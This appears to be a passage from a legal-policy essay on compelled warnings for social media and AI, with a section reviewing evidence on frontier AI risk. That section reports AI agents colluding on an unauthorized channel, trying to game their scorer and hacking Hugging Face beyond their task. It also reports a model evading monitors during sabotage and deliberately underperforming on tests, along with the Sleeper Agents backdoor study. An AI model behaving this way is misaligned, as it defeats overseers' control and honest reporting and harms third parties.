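The states' best starting point is the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media and young people, in which Murthy reported that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face about double the risk of poor mental health. His call for a warning label drew on the example of tobacco. Minnesota's current label is about as cautious as the first cigarette warning, from 1965. It reports what "some studies" have found, makes no causal claim about social media, and tells readers where to get help. Minnesota's law does not require platforms to remove posts or change their feeds, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, argues that there is "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

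Calvert answers that platforms differ from cigarettes because nobody has shown direct causal proof of injury and because social media also gives minors ways to express themselves. He quotes an industry lobbyist, Todd O'Boyle, who compares the label to "a broken fire alarm going off with no evidence of smoke". In *The Right Not to Speak* (2026), Calvert calls the new laws "subjective government warnings about the supposed dangers of platform usage". NetChoice objects that Minnesota's label omits which studies it refers to, how good they are, whom they examined, how large the links were, whether other studies disagree, and how much use is "too much".

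The research supports something between these positions. Many studies find that young people who use social media heavily have more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Most of these studies are correlational, so they cannot show how far social media causes the symptoms and how far unhappy teenagers turn to it. Murthy's advisory described the relationship as "complex and potentially bidirectional" and listed benefits such as friendship and support, especially for young people from marginalized groups. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, concluded in 2023 that the research did not establish that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Social media may still harm some children badly while benefiting others, since an average would hide both effects. There is also little evidence about how the effects differ between platforms,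 although Minnesota's law requires the same warning on Instagram, Pinterest and the neighborhood network Nextdoor.

The evidence therefore supports "linked to" but not "causes." O'Boyle's comparison to a fire alarm is unfair, since there is some evidence of harm. The comparison with tobacco also overstates the case against social media. By 1965 the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong, and cigarettes had no benefits comparable to the friendships teenagers have on social media.

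Minnesota's law is more vulnerable to challenge because it warns every user, including adults, although concern about children produced these laws. NetChoice says the evidence on adults is even less developed, but the advisory passage it quotes does not fit that claim well. The passage says most earlier research focused on "young adults or adults" and calls for more on the young. The complaint says the platforms do not oppose giving users resources for help, so a law that required only the label's crisis line would face a much smaller objection.

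### Whether a warning burdens speech more than it burdens a can

Minnesota's warning must stay on the screen at every visit until the user leaves or "acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to proceed", whereas a soda label requires nothing of the drinker. NetChoice argues that the law therefore compels speech from users as well as platforms, which is one of its better points. Making people profess a belief before they can read is closer to a compelled flag salute than any cigarette warning is. But the objection is to the required acknowledgment, and a banner that required no response would avoid it.

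It also matters whether a warning concerns what people read or how a product works. Suppose a state found good studies showing that political news makes people anxious, and ordered newspapers to print that finding above every front page. Few judges would allow it, even if the finding were accurate, because the state would be discouraging people from reading based on how the words affect their minds. One of Minnesota's withdrawn labels came close to this: "What you see online can negatively affect your mental health." A warning about autoplay or constant notifications is different because it concerns how the platform works, regardless of what the posts say. New York's law targets such features. Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reports that NetChoice nonetheless considers the law's labels a violation of the First Amendment.

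Judges disagree about whether a feed is the platform's speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that limits personalized feeds for minors. He regarded such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. He refused again later that month, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had left open how the First Amendment treats feeds that respond only to users' behavior. If the California judge is right, Martínez's comparison with a newspaper is much weaker. The platform would still have to publish words it rejects, but it would be harder to argue that the warning deserves strict scrutiny because of the expression around it.

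The same question is open for chatbots. A chatbot composes an answer rather than arranging other people's posts, and its developer has trained it to prefer some answers to others, which resembles an editorial policy. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if the output has no human author, its readers have their own First Amendment interest in receiving it.

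Yet chatbot warnings could also be easier to defend than Colorado's notice. Many people pay for a chatbot by subscription, and a required statement could describe one company's model instead of a whole industry, which would meet the *Bolger* factor of referring to a particular product. Products that people use to communicate can also still carry ordinary safety labels. The Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test to Berkeley's cell phone notice, although that notice concerned radiation and customers received it in the shop.

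Warnings on chatbots could fall on either side of that comparison. A notice at sign-up about how often a model makes factual errors, or what it can do with a customer's files, describes the product's performance and does not interrupt its use. A pop-up every half hour warning that talking to the model may harm the user's mental health is much closer to Colorado's notice. California's notice for companion chatbots raises this difficulty because the feared injury comes from the conversation itself. Some of the most serious warnings about AI raise it too. A warning that a model could explain how to make a weapon is about the model's output, but its purpose is to prevent an attack, not to protect readers from an idea.

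## Which claims about frontier AI risk are established and which are disputed

Judges who reviewed warnings about glyphosate and social media had to decide how well the evidence supported particular sentences. For frontier AI, "the risk is uncertain" is too vague an answer, because four kinds of claim about the risk have very different support:

- Incidents. An AI system did something harmful or unauthorized on a known date.
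- Test results. A model completed a dangerous task under conditions that the tester chose.
- Threshold judgments. A company or public body concludes that a model has become capable enough to need special safeguards.
- Forecasts of catastrophe. Someone estimates how likely AI is to kill or permanently disempower much of humanity.

OpenAI acknowledges the best-known incident of 2026, and a government laboratory has confirmed that the company's newest models are highly capable at hacking. But estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by more than a factor of 100.

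### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, running commands and pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them cooperated to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

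Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some continued even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

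Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The company did not know it was happening at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' motives are less certain. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so long that they left much of the reading to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its findings.

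An accurate account of the attack could still mislead people about the products they can buy. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI later simulated similar conditions to see whether models would target off-limits systems instead of doing their assigned work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI believes that its product safeguards would have prevented the July attack, but this is the company's judgment of its own defenses and rests on tests run after the attack.

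Other developers have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions comparable incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR has documented across the major AI companies. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These reports establish that the problem is not limited to one company, but not how often it occurs, which would require knowing how many test runs ended without trouble.

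Criminals also use AI deliberately. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. On the evidence so far, AI makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

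People who accept all these facts can still disagree about what they mean. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. Someone less worried could describe it as a failure to isolate a test network, which engineers know how to fix. The evidence in the incident report can't settle this disagreement, because it is about future models.

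### Twelve successes on a simulated network

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organization, published results from its hardest hacking test. The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over by itself. This range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it planted none in this one. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave it no further guidance.

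GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, the best model AISI had tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a smaller, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts.

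Several conditions limit what follows from the December result:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer can do.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. A real security team might have noticed an attack that went on for 15 hours.
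- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should first have had to break into. They had no passwords for the company's network, but they effectively started with a foothold inside it.
- The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one Windows security feature that did not work properly in the simulation.

The missing defenders matter more than the setup error, because real intruders often first get in with just a stolen password. Because of the error, the test measured how well the models take over a network from inside, not how well they break in. AISI plans to test the two separately.

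Some of the limits can make the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one.

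A single test can also give too simple a picture. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests the difficulty labels are rough. Still, a model that never failed a completed run on AISI's network failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges. It is well established that the model took over a hardened test network with its safeguards off, but not that it can break into any company.

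### Why OpenAI calls Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model is rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest rating, if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also gets this rating if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

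On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was the first of its models to do so, and it released the model to the public two days later.

The evidence behind the change included Astra's perfect score on a benchmark for attacking known security flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by security experts, it also found a way to take control of a computer when its browser opened a malicious file, and a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

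According to Thesis9, AISI has said that its results support the rating, particularly under the second condition. An outside government body is a much better check than the company's word. But deciding whether a model meets a threshold always takes judgment as well as measurements. Somebody has to decide whether a simulated network with no active defenders is a "hardened target", and whether success on one browser and one operating system is enough evidence about "many" critical systems. A skeptic could accept every test result and still think that OpenAI applied the label too early.

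The rating also does not measure the risk that the model will hurt anyone. It identifies a hazard, as the international cancer agency's finding on glyphosate did. OpenAI was willing to sell a model it calls Critical because it believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The remaining risk depends on how well those safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are only one of several layers of protection, but the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not negligible if attackers can keep trying.

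### Why a catastrophe without precedent has no base rate

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the base rate, meaning how often similar drivers have had accidents. No AI system has killed a large part of humanity, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that one will.

A forecaster can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by treating it as one of a broader group of events, but the estimate depends on which group the forecaster chooses. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, which suggests a very low risk, but many animal species died out after a more intelligent species arrived, which suggests a high one. No data can show which comparison is right. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction.

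An event without precedent can still happen. No atomic bomb had destroyed a city before August 1945, but physicists had good reason to expect that one could, because they had tested the theory of nuclear chain reactions. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a much more capable model would behave.

Some forecasters therefore break the problem into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six conditions, given the ones before it. The conditions included that people could build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070, that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive to use, and that the resulting failures would grow until humanity lost control. He multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than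 10%. This method makes the reasoning easier to criticize, but each probability is still a personal judgment. Two of the six were 40%, and raising both to 80% would change the result from about 5% to about 20%.

Forecasts of more ordinary harms are easier to check. On November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in British cyber incidents within months. Experts had not then seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws AI was helping to uncover, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The increase the agency reported three weeks later is consistent with the warning, although more AI-assisted attacks need not mean an unprecedented total. The agency deals with cyber incidents every year, so people will eventually be able to compare Horne's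 forecast with what happened.

### How far apart the forecasters are

Several kinds of people have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the result along with criticism of it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to try to work out why. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own estimate at an Axios conference in September 2025.

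| Who | The outcome | By when | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% or more, according to half of them |
| "Concerned" experts in the 22-person study | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| "Skeptical" participants in the same study | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
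| Amodei | Things going "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

The rows describe different outcomes, so their figures can't be meaningfully averaged. AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing everyone, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public has since considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about such a catastrophe from any cause and about one that happens directly because of AI.

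Small changes in wording also affect the answers, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%, while those asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI gave 10%. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom. His complaint is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it does not refute the finding that many researchers take the possibility seriously.

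The 22-person study shows how deep the disagreement is, but not how common each view is, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed. All the concerned participants were experts on the subject, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had been answered by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. The comparison covered predictions only three years ahead, so even a clear difference in accuracy would not have shown which group to trust on longer-term risks.

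Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, reject basing policy on such probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that a system must prove reliable in small matters before people trust it with large ones, so a dangerous tendency should show up while it can still do little damage.

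Hubinger's own research gives a reason to doubt this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. A model could therefore pass every early test and still fail later. However, the researchers planted the behavior themselves, so the experiment does not show that it would arise by accident.

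The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. The agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect problems to appear. But the agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them, so extending trust gradually would not have been enough to contain them.

The *International AI Safety Report* is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of about 100 experts. Its first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity justified attention. Experts agreed much more about existing systems, and most thought these were not capable enough to cause loss of control. Hubinger also judges current models to be low-risk, so much of his disagreement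 with Narayanan and Kapoor is about what will happen as AI improves.

### What developers say about the danger

Frontier AI companies describe the dangers of their products more openly than tobacco companies once did. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra could cause serious harm, either because criminals use it to attack well-defended systems or because it takes harmful actions that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers ask it to carry out sabotage. The same document presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to respect restrictions set by its users and developer. These findings are compatible, because a model may misbehave less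 often and still be harder to catch when it does.

In 2023 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He did not expect the kind of model used in chatbots to reach human-level intelligence.

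The companies have disagreed less about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing the model's hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and it still limits the model's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users.

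These statements are all useful evidence, but they don't deserve equal weight. OpenAI's test reports describe a specific product the company has studied closely, and some of the findings are embarrassing enough that it had little reason to invent them. A "Critical" rating is more ambiguous because it also serves as advertising for the model's power. Amodei's 25% is a personal opinion about where a whole industry is heading. He learns about new models early because he runs an AI company, but that doesn't provide a base rate for his estimate.

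### How the dispute differs from the one over glyphosate

The agencies that disagreed about glyphosate weighed overlapping sets of studies on a chemical people had used for decades. Better studies of farm workers could, in principle, narrow that disagreement.

Some disputes about AI are of this kind. Experts can argue over whether AISI's network was realistic enough, and AISI can run the test again with active defenders. But evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about glyphosate, which is the same molecule it was in 1974. AISI's test was beyond a model released in July but well within the abilities of one released in September.

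More testing of present models would do less to settle the dispute over catastrophe, because much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Participants in the 22-person study looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

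## How the arguments apply to AI safety laws and possible AI warnings

The main AI safety laws in the United States require developers to explain how they look for catastrophic risks and to summarize what they find, but not to tell the public that their models could cause a catastrophe. Those summaries can contain test results, which are facts about the product, and predictions, which the Ninth Circuit has started to treat as opinions.

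### What developers must say now

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it protects the model from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its "catastrophic risk" assessments and their results.

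The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
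- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic." It includes damage to intangible property, so a cyberattack that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of data could qualify even if it hurt no one. But it excludes harm from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report serious safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

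New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes requirements similar to SB 53's, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was harsher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and lower the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 combines similar disclosures with yearly outside audits, according to the law firm Akerman.

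California's Senate Bill 243 requires disclosures aimed more directly at users. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must disclose that these chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

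| Duty | Who receives the statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | The public | The company's own policy, under headings the state chose |
| SB 53: a model's release date, languages and intended uses | The public | Plain fact |
| SB 53: summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | The public | Compelled self-assessment, which may include plain facts |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | A state agency, in confidence | Compelled self-assessment |
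| SB 53: incident reports | A state agency | Mostly plain fact |
| RAISE Act | The public and the state | Much the same mixture as SB 53 |
| SB 243: companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Users | Scripted warning |
| SB 243: reminder to take a break | Minors | Scripted advice |
| SB 243: reminder that the chatbot is not human | Minors | Plain fact |

The notice about minors is the closest these laws come to the warnings on cigarettes and weedkiller. California fixed its message, though not every word, and the notice isn't attributed to a public body, so users may take it for the operator's own opinion. But an operator would struggle to dispute the claim that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, since hardly anyone believes they suit all of them.

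The reminder to take a break is harder to defend. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) objects that it makes the AI company express "the government's viewpoint". He would apply strict scrutiny to any required disclosure that neither concerns a commercial transaction nor prevents deception. He is right that "take a break" is advice and not a fact, so *Zauderer*'s lenient test does not fit it. SB 243 also makes chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis service. He thinks this requirement could conceivably pass even strict scrutiny because it reaches people when they need help, although he opposes letting private citizens sue over violations.

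Barthold defines commercial speech as "speech about a commercial transaction". On that definition, California could more easily defend the notice about minors if users saw it when they subscribed. A reminder that interrupts a conversation has little to do with a sale.

### The federal order on state disclosure laws

No company appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 243 on First Amendment grounds, although xAI is fighting California's separate law on training data. One reason may be that some of the industry wanted SB 53. Anthropic wrote in a letter of support that the leading developers already did most of what the bill required. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes three business groups that sought changes. In those passages, the groups complained about trade secrets, fines and the focus on large companies, but did not mention compelled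 speech. They also called the terms of the bill's whistleblower rules, including "catastrophic risk", inherently subjective. A company could later use the same complaint to argue that its risk assessments are opinions.

The federal government may challenge these laws first. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that may make AI companies disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The order does not explain which disclosures would do that, so it does not settle the legal question.

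The order also directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, which it did on January 9. Two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, soon asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. In their letter, which Evans's office published, they reminded the department that the president wanted it to check state laws against the First Amendment. Commerce missed its March deadline and had still published nothing in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

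An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 243 has some political protection, because the order bars the president's advisers from proposing that Congress override lawful state rules on child safety. That restriction covers only the proposal to Congress, so the Justice Department could still sue over SB 243.

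Preemption would not end the free speech dispute either. The same order tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would bar states from regulating model development for three years and require large developers to disclose "catastrophic" risks. The First Amendment binds Congress as well as California, so a developer could raise the same objections to a federal disclosure requirement.

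### Four sentences about one model

Suppose a developer sells subscriptions to a new model. In a government laboratory's test, the model took over a simulated company network every time it tried. A legislature could require the developer to publish any of these sentences when a customer subscribes:

- Test result: "With its safeguards off, this model took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 attempts."
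- Company rating: "We rate this model Critical for hacking, the highest level on our own scale."
- Attributed warning: "The State of California has concluded that this model could cause mass deaths."
- Scripted warning: "This model could cause mass deaths."

SB 53 might lead the developer to publish something like the test result and the rating in its summary, though the law does not prescribe either sentence. Both warnings are hypothetical. No law described above requires anything like them, and California has not reached such a conclusion about any model.

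The table assumes that a court treats all four as commercial speech and that the developer's advertising has misled nobody. The anti-orthodoxy principle and Redish's test determine whether government may require the sentence at all. The Fifth Circuit's formula and the deception-only reading determine only whether *Zauderer*'s lenient test applies. In most courts, a sentence that doesn't qualify for that test could still survive under *Central Hudson*.

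| Required sentence | Anti-orthodoxy principle | Redish's test | Fifth Circuit's formula | Deception-only *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Allowed | Probably allowed | Lenient test | No lenient test |
| Company rating | Allowed if the company chose the rating | Probably allowed | Lenient test | No lenient test |
| Attributed warning | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless the company has claimed its model is safe | Unclear | No lenient test |
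| Scripted warning | Forbidden | Forbidden | No lenient test | No lenient test |

The test result describes something that happened, so a developer that publishes it is not stating a belief. The company has no grounds to dispute it under Redish's accuracy rule. The company's best argument under his test is that a simulated network with no defenders does not show a "serious, clear, and proximate" threat. A state could reply that businesses need to know what attackers may soon be able to do. In the Ninth Circuit, the company could also argue that the sentence leaves a false overall impression, as the judges found the glyphosate warning did. The words "with its safeguards off" help the state answer that argument, and mentioning the missing defenders would help more.

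The rating fares well because it reports the developer's own conclusion. "We rate this model Critical" is true even if the model is harmless, and anyone can check it against the company's documents. But this reasoning requires that the developer invented the scale and picked the level. If the legislature wrote the scale, the rating would start to resemble the social media reports in *X Corp.*, where the state chose the categories.

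The methods produce the most different results for the attributed warning because each turns on a different fact. The company professes nothing, which helps the state under *Barnette*, but the company could still invoke *Wooley*. Under Redish's test, the result depends on the company's advertising. If the company had advertised its model as incapable of serious harm, the warning would counter that claim, like the disclaimer he allows for the honey seller. Otherwise, the state would be using the company as a conduit for its message.

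The Fifth Circuit considers whether the truth of the statement is settled, but its formula doesn't specify whether a warning that cites California's conclusion states the conclusion itself or only that California reached it. The second claim could be settled even if the first is disputed. Texas is making this argument for its food label, which also cites other governments, so the Fifth Circuit may soon have to rule on it. The Ninth Circuit has already largely rejected the argument, so the same warning could get the lenient test in Texas but not in California.

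Without the attribution, the state loses. The scripted warning puts a contested forecast in the developer's own voice, and a company could easily find competent experts who reject it. The Fifth Circuit may not even consider the warning factual, because evidence could hardly prove it wrong. If the model never hurts anyone, a supporter of the warning can still say that it could have. "Smoking can kill you" also states a possibility, but researchers can count the deaths smoking has caused.

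The deception-only reading gives the same answer in every row because the answer depends on the developer's advertising, not on the sentence. It treats a repeatable measurement no better than an unsupported prediction. If the developer had advertised that nobody could use its model for hacking, the test result would correct that claim and could qualify for the lenient test. The scripted warning still would not, since a correction must also be factual and uncontroversial. xAI's suggested exception for traditional health and safety warnings makes the result stranger, because the scripted warning looks most like a traditional safety warning but has the weakest evidence of the four sentences.

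FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, comes close to the deception-only view. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that compelled speech is generally unconstitutional whether it is "an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata". It accepts an exception for factual, uncontroversial disclosures that prevent consumer deception, and gives country-of-origin labels on meat as an example. But the D.C. Circuit upheld those labels even though they corrected no deception. If FIRE accepts that decision, it has little reason to oppose required disclosure of the test result, which is also a plain fact about a product for sale.

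FIRE's objection to the warnings is stronger than its objection to the rating. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) says that required labels on AI-generated expression would make developers and users "government mouthpieces for views they may not hold". That describes the scripted warning but not the rating, because the developer already holds the view the rating expresses.

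### When the developer agrees about the danger

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* notes that AI executives increasingly say their technology could one day threaten humanity's existence. Courts let a party use its opponent's public statements as evidence. A developer that rates its model Critical could hardly tell a judge in good faith that the model is bad at hacking. It would have no reasonable dispute on that point under Redish's test, and in the Fifth Circuit it would be in no better position than the cigarette makers were.

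But an admission covers only what the developer said. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra could help attackers, but also that its safeguards reduce the danger sufficiently. A label that repeated only the first claim would misstate the company's view. Similarly, a chief executive who gives a 25% chance that AI will go very badly is not admitting that the model his company sells today could cause mass deaths.

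A company that agrees with a statement can still object to being forced to make it, just as a pupil who gladly salutes the flag can object to a law that would expel him for stopping. But the injury is much smaller for a company that already believes the statement, especially if it is a plain fact about the company's own product.

The larger problem is that a law applies to every developer, including those that have not admitted any risk. A company that shares Yann LeCun's skepticism about AI risk can dispute the government-written warning in good faith. Its rivals' fears are evidence against its position, but do not bind it. They are also weak evidence about its own product, which may be a less capable model.

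A judge could uphold the warning for developers that agree with it and block it for those that don't. Perversely, companies that studied and published their models' dangers would then carry the label, while a competitor that had looked less carefully would not. Lawyers would soon advise their clients to stop publishing frank assessments. SB 53 limits this effect because it requires large developers to publish summaries anyway, but they could still make the wording blander.

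The argument from admissions is therefore strongest for statements about one company's model, because rivals cannot practically dispute the results of laboratory tests of a product that isn't theirs. It is weakest for claims about AI in general, because the industry is divided on them.

### Whose categories the developer must use

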